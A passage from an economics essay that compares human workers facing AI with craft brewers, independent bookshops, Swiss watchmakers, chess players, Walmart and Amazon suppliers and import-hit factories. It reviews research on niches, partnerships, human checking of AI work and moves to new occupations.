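The number of craft breweries reached a record 9,761 in 2023, according to the Brewers Association's *Jobs, on-premise sales, and the number of operating craft breweries*. The association's *Annual Report Includes Release of 2025 Production Data* (2026) lists 9,578 in 2025, with 300 openings and 481 closures that year. That 2025 total is almost certainly too high, according to Beervana's *The Final Numbers for Craft Beer in 2025 Are … Not Great*.

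Craft beer's corrected market share was 13.4 percent by volume, according to New School Beer's *Major Revisions to the Brewers Association's 2025 Industry Production Report* (2026). The Brewer Magazine's *Brewpub Models See Least Negative Impact* puts its share of spending at 24.8 percent. These figures imply that a barrel of craft beer sells for about twice as much as a barrel of other beer, partly because more craft beer is sold by the glass.

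The niche has since stopped growing. Craft volume fell by an estimated 4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Could craft beer be seeing the start of a second wave?* (Mason, 2026). In November, *Industry-Wide Rationalization Expected to Continue* (Licata, 2026) listed craft among the categories leading beer's loss of market share.

Small breweries created many jobs for their size, though not especially well-paid ones. Breweries of all kinds employed 34,251 people in 1997, according to the *Industry Statistics Sampler* from that year's economic census. Employment hit a low of 24,864 in 2010, then rose to 58,580 in 2016 (Delaney and Haines 2017, *Industry On Tap*). Average weekly pay fell from $1,293 in 2006 to $969 in 2016, probably because small breweries and their tasting rooms pay less than big plants do. The Brewers Association's broader count, which includes restaurant and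 bar staff, gives 191,000 craft beer jobs in 2025, or roughly one American job in 800.

It is hard to tell how many customers care who brews their beer. Elzinga and colleagues describe "phantom" brands, which big brewers sell as if they were craft beers. The most successful is Blue Moon, whose label does not mention that Coors developed it. Samuel Adams became the best-selling craft beer while a larger brewery in Pittsburgh was making it under contract. Some purists objected, but many drinkers either did not know or did not mind.

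Drinkers who visit a brewery can see who makes the beer, and breweries built around visitors have done better. In 2025 production fell by 1.7 percent at brewpubs, which serve their own beer with food, and by 8.9 percent at microbreweries, which sell mostly through shops and bars. But visitors may be paying more for a pleasant evening than for the brewer's identity.

### Bookshops after Amazon

Independent bookshops faced stronger competitors, first the Barnes & Noble superstores and then Amazon. Publishers Weekly's *The Changing World of Bookselling* (2022) reports that the United States had 5,500 independent bookselling companies with 7,000 shops in 1995, and 1,401 companies with 1,651 shops in 2009. By May 2026 there were 3,417 companies with 3,783 locations, according to Shelf Awareness's *The ABA Annual Meeting & Community Forum* (2026). After this recovery, there were about 62 percent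 as many companies as in 1995 and 54 percent as many locations.

These figures count members of the American Booksellers Association, so a shop that has been open for years adds to the total when it joins. Of the 605 new members that opened in 2025, 399 had permanent premises, and the rest were pop-ups, vans and websites.

Bookselling looks weaker when measured by sales and jobs than by the number of companies. Independents had 18 percent of adult book sales in 1996, and Publishers Weekly reports that their share shrank over the next two decades. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Despite Our Love of All Things Electronic, Bookstores Still Relevant* (2021) shows that the number of bookshops, including chains, fell from 12,151 in 1998 to 6,045 in 2019. They employed 83,319 people in 2016, 45 percent fewer than in 2008, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bookstores*. Independents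 were reopening during most of those years, but they added far fewer jobs than chains such as Borders cut.

*Reinventing Retail* (Raffaelli, 2020) attributes the return of independent bookstores to community, curation and convening. The owner is part of the town, picks books with local readers in mind, and holds events where people meet. AI could probably match the curation, since software already recommends books, but being part of the town would be harder for it.

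Competitors can also learn from independent bookstores. Axios' *Fewer people are reading, but bookstores are making a comeback anyway* (2026) describes how James Daunt, the head of Barnes & Noble, revived the chain by letting local managers choose their stock. Italie's *Independent book stores are growing as people look for community* (2026) reports that the chain opened more than 100 stores in two years, and that the owner of Volume Books in Chicago blamed one of them for putting her out of business.

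Italie also reports that people rarely open bookshops for the money. Many owners are retirees or want a more meaningful second career. Kelley Hartnett, a marketing consultant who had always wanted a bookshop, began by selling from a converted cargo trailer. When people will accept a low income to do work they love, the number of shops can grow even if the shops barely pay. Raffaelli similarly told the American Booksellers Association that more shops did not prove the trade was healthy, because margins and profits varied so widely.

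### Watches that keep worse time

In an interview with the American Booksellers Association, Raffaelli compared bookshops with Swiss watchmaking, another trade that declined when a new technology arrived but later recovered. The new technology was the quartz watch, which the Japanese company Seiko first sold in 1969. Quartz watches soon became cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones. A good mechanical watch gains or loses a few seconds a day, while a cheap quartz watch takes about a week to drift that far.

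Swiss watchmaking employed around 90,000 people in 1970 and little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s. More than half of its roughly 1,600 firms disappeared. The industry then began to sell mechanical watches as luxury goods, and it employed about 65,000 people in 2024, though some of them make quartz watches. Switzerland now produces about 2 percent of the world's watches, but these bring in roughly half the money watchmakers earn worldwide.

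| | Earlier level | Low point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brewing firms | Almost 1,000 (just after Prohibition) | 43 (1983) | 9,578, craft only (2025) |
| US brewery jobs, narrow count | 34,251 (1997) | 24,864 (2010) | 58,580 (2016) |
| US independent bookselling companies | 5,500 (1995) | 1,401 (2009) | 3,417 (2025) |
| Swiss watch jobs | About 90,000 (1970) | Just over 30,000 (mid-1980s) | About 65,000 (2024) |

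Of the three industries, watchmaking is the most encouraging for workers who charge far more than AI. A Swiss mechanical watch can easily cost 100 times as much as a quartz watch that keeps better time, yet millions of people buy one. A craft beer costs perhaps twice as much as an ordinary one, which is little help to a translator who charges $200 for what AI does for $1.

Most people who buy luxury watches do so only a few times in their lives, and they often buy them because few other people can afford to. A luxury loses some of its appeal when everyone has it, so status can support an expensive niche but not an economy full of them. The watch industry's recovery also took decades. A watchmaker who lost his job at 50 in 1975 had probably retired before the industry was hiring watchmakers again.

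### When people know who made it, and when they don't

Psychologists have tested whether people value the same work differently when they think a person made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings, each randomly labelled as made by a person or by an AI. People liked the paintings more, and judged them more beautiful, more profound and worth more, when they were labelled as human-made. Since AI had made every painting, only the label can explain the difference.

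*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) found that readers correctly guessed whether a poem was by a famous poet or by AI only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Readers who did not know the author tended to prefer the AI poems, but those told a poem was by AI rated it lower.

People also care who gives them emotional support. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports a study in which people described a difficult situation and read a reply. Replies from AI made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, but the effect weakened when people learned that AI had written them.

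Most such experiments ask for ratings, and participants can rate a human painter higher without spending anything. Paying for the human's painting when the alternative is nearly free is a much harder test. The experiments do suggest that the premium depends more on the label than on anything buyers can see, hear or read in the work, so human artists need some way to prove they made it.

Suppose a buyer would pay $400 for an illustration by a person and $10 for the same picture by AI, but can't tell them apart. If she believes that a share *h* of the pictures on sale as human-made really are, the most she will pay for one is

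*400h + 10(1 − h)*

An illustrator who needs $300 to make the picture can sell it to the buyer only if *h* is at least about three quarters. Anyone who passes off an AI picture as their own can make nearly $300 on it. As more people do so, *h* falls, honest illustrators give up, and *h* falls further. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

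Artists can help buyers trust that a person did the work by filming themselves making it, selling in person or building a reputation they would hate to lose. The risk of AI work being passed off as human is lowest in live performance, where the audience can see a pianist's hands. It is highest for text, images and recorded music sold online by strangers.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Machines surpassed chess players before almost anyone else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Yet people kept playing and watching chess. Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, and the 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Programs play better games against each other than people do, but far fewer people watch them.

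Chess shows that an audience can care about a contest between people even when a machine plays much better than both, but it is little evidence of how many people can make a living that way. About 2,000 people have ever earned the title of grandmaster, the highest in chess. Many of those who make a living from the game teach or stream, because most prize money goes to a small group at the top. Millions of spectators can watch the same game, so a larger audience mainly makes the best players richer.

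The game also relies on strict checks. A weak player with a hidden phone could beat the world champion, so organizers of major tournaments search players and ban devices. Few clients would go to that much trouble to make sure a person wrote their report.

### Therapists and athletes

Pascual Restrepo, the economist whose wage model the Econlib essay cites, doubts that a preference for people puts any kind of work beyond AI's reach. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the amount of some kind of work that gets done as

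*X = L + Q/α*

Here *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute AI spends on the task, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If *α* is 200 for an hour of therapy, then 2,000 units of compute replace ten hours with a therapist. If no amount of compute could replace the therapist, *α* would be infinite and AI would add nothing. Restrepo assumes *α* will eventually be finite for every kind of work.

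He considers the objection that a therapist's human touch might be impossible to replicate, and answers that enough compute can make up for it in other ways. He imagines a system that performs as well as the best therapists, is available at any hour, has perfect information about the patient and never tires. It might be too expensive to use, but he doubts that a patient who could have it would insist on a human. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked a human touch. In the model, a strong preference for people raises *α* but leaves it finite.

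Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply with the example of athletes. Sports matter to people because of human struggle, achievement and connection, so it is hard to imagine any amount of compute replacing an athlete. Motorcycles, for example, have not replaced sprinters in the 100 meters, even though they are faster.

Both examples are convincing because the buyers want different things. The parent of a sick child wants whatever treatment works best. The sports fan wants to see a person win, so a faster machine is no substitute. Therapy is one of the difficult cases in between. Some people would be happy with anything that made them less anxious, while others want another person to understand them. Yin and colleagues' results fit both motives, since the AI's replies worked better but lost some of their effect when people knew they came from an AI.

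Thompson and colleagues concede that their objection may not matter much for Restrepo's main conclusions about growth, because an economy can keep growing without automating athletes' work. Restrepo himself suggests that arts and crafts, literature and hospitality might remain human work because growth does not depend on them, though the cost of the compute that could replace these workers would still cap their pay.

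The writer Andrew Mayne argues that trust between people gives human workers a different advantage. Trust can mean confidence that the work is correct, and AI could earn that with a good enough record, as factories did with beer drinkers in Hong Kong. But clients may also want someone who will answer for a mistake and has a reputation to lose. That is a better reason to keep a person, although one accountant could take responsibility for work that once took twenty.

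### How many people such demand could employ

The argument about therapists matters far more for jobs than the one about athletes. A therapist sees perhaps six clients a day, so if most people insist on a human therapist, the world needs many of them. The same goes for nurses, teachers and child carers, who together number around ten million in the United States. If people prefer human work mainly in sports, art and luxury goods, that preference probably supports far fewer jobs.

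The total depends on how much people spend as well as on how strongly they feel. Let *Y* be all consumer spending, *s* the share of it that goes to things people want from a human, *k* the part of that money that reaches workers, and *w* a worker's yearly pay. The number of jobs is then

*N = sYk / w*

In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, residents spend $6 million a year. AI is better at every task, and human workers keep only the jobs where customers insist on a person. If 10 percent of the town's spending goes to those jobs and 60 percent of that reaches workers, it pays six people $60,000 each. If the town's spending triples, it pays 18. To employ all 100 at that wage, spending would have to rise almost seventeenfold, or a much larger share of it would have to go to human work.

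Rising incomes could help human workers. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as people grow richer, they shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education, where a human presence often matters. In the past, however, buying more of these things nearly always meant paying more people, because only people could provide them. With superior AI, a rich household could spend heavily on medicine and films without paying any doctors or actors. The best hope may be that human work becomes a luxury as machine work gets cheap, as mechanical watches did when quartz watches became cheap.

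Greater wealth would also increase the supply of such work. Thompson and colleagues point out that once people have met their basic needs, they may look for work that lets them create or learn. The bookshop owners who came from other careers are an early example. If AI makes many people comfortable enough to paint, write or run a small shop for pleasure, those who paint for a living will compete with people who would do it for free.

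## Working as a supplier or partner to the stronger competitor

A weaker producer can sometimes make a living by supplying something a stronger one lacks. Small factories supply Walmart, and merchants sell products on Amazon's website that Amazon doesn't stock. Workers could do the parts of a job that AI can't, or check what it produces. Such partnerships mostly depend on AI being better at most tasks but not all. If AI were better at everything, people could contribute only by taking on tasks that would otherwise use compute needed for more valuable work.

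How the two sides share the gain depends on what each could do without the other. Suppose a jam maker can produce a jar for $2, and the supermarket's next cheapest source charges $3. Any price in between benefits both. If nobody else can make the jam for $2, and other shops also want it, the price may end up close to $3. If ten other makers can also produce it for $2, the supermarket can make them compete until the price is barely above cost. Similarly, a human contribution can be essential to AI's work and still pay badly if many people can provide it.

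### Walmart's suppliers in Mexico

Walmart entered Mexico through a joint venture in 1991, and within ten years it controlled nearly half of the retail market. *Supplier Responses to Wal-Mart's Invasion of Mexico* (Iacovone, Javorcik and colleagues, 2011) examines how this affected manufacturers, first through interviews with companies and industry experts and then through factory records.

Small manufacturers could reach customers across the country by delivering to one Walmart depot and leaving the rest to Walmart. Walmart also paid on time, which other chains often did not. But its offers were take-it-or-leave-it and, judging by studies of its American business, often 5 to 25 percent below what other shops paid. It also demanded a lower price every year unless the supplier improved the product.

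In the researchers' model, manufacturers with appealing products accept these terms and grow, while the others keep selling through traditional shops and lose customers. Manufacturers whose products are just good enough for Walmart end up worse off than if Walmart had never entered the market. They sell to it anyway because they would do worse if they refused while their rivals accepted. A translator who takes a pay cut to correct AI drafts may be in the same position.

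The factory records cover 6,867 plants from 1993 to 2002. Iacovone and colleagues compared plants that made the kinds of goods Walmart sells with other plants, across states where Walmart had a larger or smaller share of retail floor space. Their estimates imply that when this share rose by 10 percentage points, sales at the smallest quarter of plants fell by about 41 percent relative to their industry's average, while sales at the largest quarter rose by about 35 percent. Average pay rose by about 20 percent at the largest plants and fell by about 6 percent at the smallest. Walmart's arrival had almost no effect on how many plants closed.

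The researchers could not tell from the records which plants sold to Walmart, so they used a plant's size as a sign of how appealing its products were. They also found no clear pattern in prices. The evidence that Walmart squeezed its suppliers therefore comes from the interviews and the model, not the factory data.

Supplying a dominant entrant such as Walmart seems to have worked well for strong manufacturers and their staff. But Walmart needed someone else to make the goods, and workers who supply AI are in a weaker position if it can learn to make them too.

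### Sellers on Amazon's marketplace

Amazon is a closer parallel, because it can stock almost anything its partners sell. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, identified 163,853 products that only independent merchants were selling on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon itself was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. If it kept that pace, it would be selling about 30 percent after ten years.

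Amazon tended to choose products that sold well, had good reviews, cost more and were cheap to ship. It was less likely to choose products whose sellers had to answer many questions from customers. Zhu and Liu could not tell whether Amazon wanted to avoid that work or to encourage merchants to keep doing it. Either way, the need to answer questions would protect merchants less against AI, which can answer them cheaply.

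After Amazon began selling the products itself, they sold better and shipping cost less. The original merchants were 6 percentage points more likely to stop selling the product than merchants of similar products that Amazon did not sell. They also cut the total number of products they offered on Amazon by 24 percent relative to unaffected merchants. They hardly changed their prices.

A later study of the Chinese online retailer JD.com found more favorable results for sellers. Their prices and revenues rose after JD.com began to compete with them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But JD.com entered only 18 of the nearly 2,300 product groups during the month studied, too few to show that its entry caused the increases. The study's explanation assumes that a platform will stay out of a market if entering would drive away merchants who pay it commissions. *Friends or foes?*, Zhu's later review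 of research on such platforms, found that both the platforms' motives and the effects on merchants varied.

Commissions seem to offer some protection. Zhu and Liu found that, after accounting for other differences, Amazon was slightly less likely to copy a product if the merchant already paid Amazon to store and deliver it. A worker could similarly make replacement less attractive by accepting a smaller share of the gain, but the job would then pay less.

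Workers also risk teaching their partner things it may use to compete with them. Amazon could see which of its third-party sellers' products sold well before it chose what to copy. Similarly, a company that records how its experts correct an AI's mistakes can use the corrections to train a system that needs fewer of them.

### When one step still needs a person

The best case for partnership with AI comes from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The theory describes work in which one bad step can ruin everything else, so the value of each step depends on how well the others go. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to workers who divide their time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others better.

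Suppose a lawyer has eight hours to split between research and strategy for a case. Each step's quality equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the case is $50 times the product of the two qualities. With four hours on each step, the value is 4 × 4 × $50, or $800. Now suppose AI does the research at a quality of 6. Without the lawyer, the case would be worth nothing, because strategy would have a quality of zero. If the lawyer spends all eight hours on strategy, the value rises to 6 × 8 × $50, or $2,400.

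Then AI learns to do the last step, strategy, at a quality of 7. The lawyer is still a better strategist, but AI can now produce a case worth $2,100 by itself. Hiring the lawyer therefore adds only $300, which is less than the lawyer could produce before AI came along.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise while AI does only part of a job, and that forecasts that only count the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that the effect on pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker. Pay also depends on how many people can do the remaining work. If AI takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and leaves the difficult cases, fewer people qualify and pay may rise. Pay may fall if AI takes over the difficult part, as it might with an electrician's diagnoses.

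(Restrepo uses "bottleneck" in another sense, as Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, explain: it means work that long-run growth depends on, whoever does it.)

A job with many essential tasks is safer for a while. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a simple formula. If AI can do a share *β* of all tasks, and a job has *τ* core tasks drawn at random, the chance that AI can do the whole job is

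*β^τ*

If a job has ten core tasks and AI's ability to do each is independent of the others, the chance that AI can do all ten is about one in 1,000 when it can do half of all tasks in the economy. The chance rises to 35 percent when AI can do 90 percent of tasks, and to 90 percent when it can do 99 percent. Workers could therefore see AI take over many tasks with few job losses, and then lose most of the jobs quite late. In practice the losses would probably start earlier, because the tasks in one job tend to be alike, and an AI that can do one can often do another.

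Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than the earlier ones. Installing AI is expensive, and *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that a firm is more likely to pay for it if the AI can replace the whole job. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which AI improves as it gathers data, and finds that automation eventually reaches every task, even when the tasks depend on one another.

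Managing AI could be one of the last jobs people keep. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy with twelve specialists, who either write or code, and two coordinators, who are bad at both but help others work together. Before AI arrives, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. Once AI is better than anyone at writing and coding but only average at coordinating, coordinators earn 0.48, which is more than the specialists' 0.39 but only a fifth of what coordinators earned before, although goods are cheaper too. When AI also becomes better than people at coordinating, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep theirs in a small market.

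In another version of the model, specialists who work in teams with AI lose their places gradually as AI gets better at their tasks. But when specialists work in firms without AI, all twelve lose their jobs at once when firms run entirely by AI become cheaper.

### Chess teams of people and computers

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. It ended in a 3–3 draw. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The computers removed much of his advantage because neither player now missed simple tactics.

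In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. For a time, a person far weaker than the best programs could still make a team stronger than a program playing alone.

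Teams were still winning such tournaments in 2014, but the programs kept improving. A person who overrules one of today's best programs is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In top-level correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use computers. Almost every game now ends in a draw, so the person has little left to add.

The partnership therefore outlasted Kasparov's defeat by roughly 15 to 20 years. People may keep a place in other work for longer, because a chess program has complete information about the board, while AI often lacks facts that a worker knows. But AI is improving much faster in many fields than chess programs did. The 2005 result is also not entirely good news for people already in an occupation, because the best partners for the computers were not the best chess players.

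### Checking the work and answering for it

If AI does most of the work, people might still make a living by checking it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling fast, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking the result can fall. Checking would then become the scarce part of production, and people who could do it well would be valuable.

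How much an employer will pay for a check depends on how often AI is wrong. Let *e* be the chance of a serious error in a document, *c* the share of such errors that a person catches, and *H* the harm an error does. A check is worth

*e × c × H*

If AI makes a serious error in 5 percent of documents, a human checker catches 80 percent of those errors, and each uncaught error does $2,000 of harm, then checking a document is worth $80 to an employer, who would pay $40 for it. If AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, the check is worth only $16, and the checker loses the work despite being as good at it as before. But if the employer then trusts AI with documents where an error does $20,000 of harm, a check is worth $160. Human checking therefore keeps its value only if the harm per error grows by at least as large a factor as the error rate shrinks.

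Catalini and colleagues themselves call the arrangement "dynamically unstable". People learn to check work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI is taking over those junior tasks. Senior experts help train their replacements whenever they write down what they know. Firms may also skip worthwhile checks because part of the harm from an error falls on other people.

Employers could have AI do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because AI systems can miss the same errors. That is a good reason to keep some human checkers, though a firm might get part of the benefit from a second system built by a different company. If AI is better at all tasks, it is also better at checking, so a human check adds value only where people notice errors that AI tends to miss.

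Taking responsibility is different, because it does not require the person to be better than AI at anything. A client may want somebody to sue if a building collapses, but few workers could pay for the damage. An engineer with $300,000 in savings cannot compensate the owners of a $50 million building, so the client relies on the engineer's firm and its insurer. Those companies could accept liability for AI's designs directly if its record was good enough. The engineer would then keep the job only if the law or the insurer required a human signature.

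### What it costs to use a weaker partner

Even when a person can do a step more cheaply than AI, handing it over means somebody has to explain the job, wait for the result, check it and fix mistakes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that these costs can outweigh comparative advantage.

In one example, a job has three steps, and the employer pays only for human time. The first step takes 25 minutes of a person's time without AI and slightly more with it. The second takes 6 minutes without AI but about 12 with it, because AI usually fails and a person has to check every attempt. The third takes 8 minutes without AI and about 4.4 with it. If the employer assigns each step to whichever is cheaper, people do the first two, AI does the third, and the job takes about 35.4 minutes of human time.

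The employer can do better by letting AI attempt all three steps in a row and having a person check only the final result. AI needs about four attempts on average, and each check takes 4 minutes, so the total is 15.6 minutes. The person was almost twice as fast as AI at the second step but no longer does it, because stopping for a person there would interrupt the AI's sequence of steps.

There is some evidence that employers already work this way. Demirer and colleagues compared similar steps in different workflows and found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the adjacent ones. A worker's job may therefore depend partly on how good AI is at other people's tasks.

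Delay could matter even more. If AI can finish the rest of a project in an hour, waiting until tomorrow for a person's contribution delays the whole project by a day. Even if the person charges only $20, the delay could cost thousands of dollars.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a far superior AI would bother to trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, replies that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks inside walls and keeping other insects off crops. By her estimate, a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because ants can't understand instructions or a promise of payment. AI can talk to people, so it would not have this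 problem with them.

Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can, so people could be less useful to AI than ants would be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. That is a reason to bargain with people, but it would give them little work to do.

Critics also argue that some people would break or sabotage such agreements, which would make dealing with the rest less attractive. They add that even if AI and people can talk, doing so takes time and effort, so AI might find that dealing with people isn't worthwhile, as Adam might with Betty.

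Such costs can cancel the gain from using a person. Suppose AI can transcribe a page of old handwriting for 50 cents' worth of compute, and a person will do it for 30 cents, a saving of 20 cents. If each handover adds 25 cents for instructions, waiting and checking, the person's page costs 55 cents, so it is cheaper for AI to do the work itself.

More generally, let *a* be AI's cost per page, *h* the person's price, *f* the cost of a handover and *n* the number of pages handed over at once. The person gets the work only if

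*a − h > f / n*

In the comparative-advantage argument, wages fall until people are worth hiring. Here, a person transcribing single pages could get the work by charging less than 25 cents a page. But if AI's cost fell to 20 cents a page, the person would not get the work even by doing it for free, because the handover alone would cost more than having AI transcribe the page.

Larger batches preserve more of the saving. If one 25-cent handover covers 100 pages, the original saving of 20 cents a page comes to $20, of which $19.75 remains. People are therefore more likely to keep work they can do for weeks without supervision than work that comes in small pieces. But checking 100 pages usually costs more than checking one, and a misunderstanding at the start can spoil the whole batch.

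If AI does the explaining and checking, handovers should also get cheaper as the price of compute falls. But cheaper compute would not make people work faster or make fewer mistakes, so the cost of waiting for them and correcting their errors could remain long after instructing them becomes almost free.

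## Moving to other products and other occupations

In Ricardo's theory, a weaker producer who loses one line of work takes up another. If Adam's new technology favors bananas strongly enough, Betty stops growing them and plants carrots. She needs no training, loan or time to switch, because the theory compares only the situations before and after the change and leaves out the move between them.

Moving to another occupation is harder than moving to another product. A translator can become a nurse only if a nearby hospital has a vacancy, the translator can qualify for it, and AI doesn't take over the work before the training has been worthwhile. Suppose 80 percent of displaced translators live near a suitable vacancy, 60 percent of those can qualify, and the new job lasts for 70 percent of those who do. Although none of these conditions looks very demanding, only about a third of the translators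 end up with lasting work.

### Factories that changed industries

Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Survival of the best fit*, studied about 245,000 American factories between 1977 and 1997, while imports from low-wage countries were growing. They counted a country as low-wage if its income per head was below 5 percent of the American level, as in China and India. For each industry, they calculated the share of goods sold in the United States that came from these countries. They then checked, at five-year intervals, which factories had closed, grown or moved to another industry.

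Many factories closed. Where the low-wage share was 4.7 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical difference between industries), the average factory's risk of closing within five years rose by 2.2 points, from about 27 percent. Employment at surviving factories also grew more slowly, by about 2 percentage points a year. Factories with more machinery per worker did better than others in the same industry, but the researchers were surprised to find that a more skilled workforce gave little protection.

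In each five-year period, 7.8 percent of the surviving factories switched to a different main industry. As trade theory predicts, their new industries used more skilled labor and more machinery, and the low-wage share of sales was 5.6 points lower.

Whether imports caused the moves is less clear. Bernard and colleagues found only a weak link between imports from low-wage countries and switching, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used tariffs and freight costs to isolate the effect of imports. Their estimates imply that of 1,000 average factories, about 265 would close within five years and 57 would switch industries. If the low-wage import share were 4.7 percentage points higher, about 287 would close and about 57 would still switch. Tougher competition closed more factories without moving many more to safer products.

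These figures miss factories that changed products within the same industry, such as a shirtmaker that started making uniforms, so they understate how many factories adapted. But the study also omits the smallest factories, which are the most similar to a single worker, because the Census Bureau had too little information about them.

### Shops that changed what they sold

A shop can change its products more easily than a factory can. The Vindicator's *KANSAS Retailers find niche to survive Wal-Mart* describes a hardware store owner named Koontz who stocked less motor oil and fewer car filters, and more plumbing supplies and paint. He also took special orders for items such as a grill for an outdoor cooker. Koontz had to find new suppliers, but he kept his building, his customers and most of what he knew, whereas a translator who retrains as a nurse keeps very little.

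Even so, few shops changed much. For *When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, McGee and Festervand surveyed all 658 retailers in five rural Midwestern towns where Walmart had opened between 1989 and 1994, and received 222 usable replies. Before Walmart arrived, only 17 percent of these shops had made a serious effort to add product lines, 21 percent to drop some, and 17 percent to diversify into other businesses or services. More than half had not diversified at all. After the opening, most shops relied on strengths they probably already had. About two thirds put considerable emphasis on higher-quality goods, and 62 percent on personal service.

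The survey is poor evidence about whether changing helped. Shops that lost sales had changed more than the others, presumably because they had more reason to. Peterson and McGee (2000), in *Survivors of "W-day"*, surveyed businesses in Nebraska and Kansas and likewise found worse performance among those that had changed their strategy more. Neither result means the changes did harm. Shops that had already closed could not reply to either survey, so nobody knows how many of them had tried new products and failed.

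*When Wal-Mart Enters* (Ailawadi, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence, from the comparison of chain stores described earlier. The discount stores, which were most like Walmart, typically lost about 40 percent of their sales. They reduced their range in 55 percent of the product categories studied, even though bigger reductions were associated with bigger losses.

One likely reason is that selling fewer products saves money immediately, while new products cost money before they bring in customers. Workers who have just lost their income face a similar choice between taking the first job available and spending two years training for a better one.

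### Places that recovered and workers who did not

In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American areas competing with Chinese imports had lost factory jobs without gaining enough other jobs to replace them. A follow-up, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to examine separately whether the areas and the workers recovered.

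The table shows their estimates for an area whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average. All figures are in percentage points and relative to less exposed areas. The first three rows measure jobs as a share of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
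| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 these places had more than replaced the lost jobs, although it took over a decade and most of the rapid growth came after 2014. The share of residents with a job still did not recover, because the population had grown too. Most of the new jobs went to people who had been children in 2000 or to immigrants taking their first job in the United States. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These industries tend to pay less than manufacturing.

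Some factory workers changed industries. Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, those in more exposed areas were 2.5 percentage points more likely by 2019 to have a local job outside manufacturing. But the growth in such jobs was roughly ten times larger than this movement of former factory workers into them, and it became rapid only around 2014, when a worker who was 45 in 2000 was 59. By 2019 the factory workers from more exposed areas were nearly as likely to be employed as their counterparts in less exposed areas, but less likely to have a high-paying job. Autor and colleagues report that they never fully recovered their lost earnings. Workers who started with low pay did worst, while the best-paid third largely recovered.

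Factory workers in the exposed areas became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although Camagni had expected workers to leave a weak region. Autor and colleagues think cheaper housing may have encouraged people to stay.

They also suggest, but did not test, that public money paid for much of the new work. As former factory workers aged, they qualified for Social Security pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Local hospitals hired younger staff to care for them. If so, these areas depended partly on money from the rest of the country. A country whose workers lost out to AI would have to raise that money itself, perhaps by taxing the owners of AI.

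Autor and colleagues cite research showing that Germany and Switzerland, whose exports to China grew strongly, lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain did. German firms competed with China but also sold to it. AI does not buy goods for itself, so displaced workers would have to sell to its owners and to other people.

Moving to another industry did not always protect a factory from import competition for long. According to Bernard and colleagues, low-wage countries supplied only about 5 percent of American electronics imports in the years before 1992. After 2000, electronics was one of the industries most exposed to Chinese competition. A clothing factory that had switched to electronics to escape cheap imports could have faced them again within about ten years.

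### A few trades or nearly all of them

Walmart competed with shops in a few lines of trade, so displaced owners and their staff had many others to enter. In *Businesses that Open or Expand After the Opening of Walmart Supercenters*, Schwartau (2015) studied 13 Minnesota cities where a supercenter opened between 2000 and 2008. Local officials listed 779 retail and consumer service businesses that had opened or expanded after the supercenter arrived, including 135 places to eat or drink, 57 providers of personal care such as hairdressing, and 26 car repair businesses. Schwartau did not count closures or check whether any of the new owners had lost a shop to Walmart, but the list does show that there were other trades to enter.

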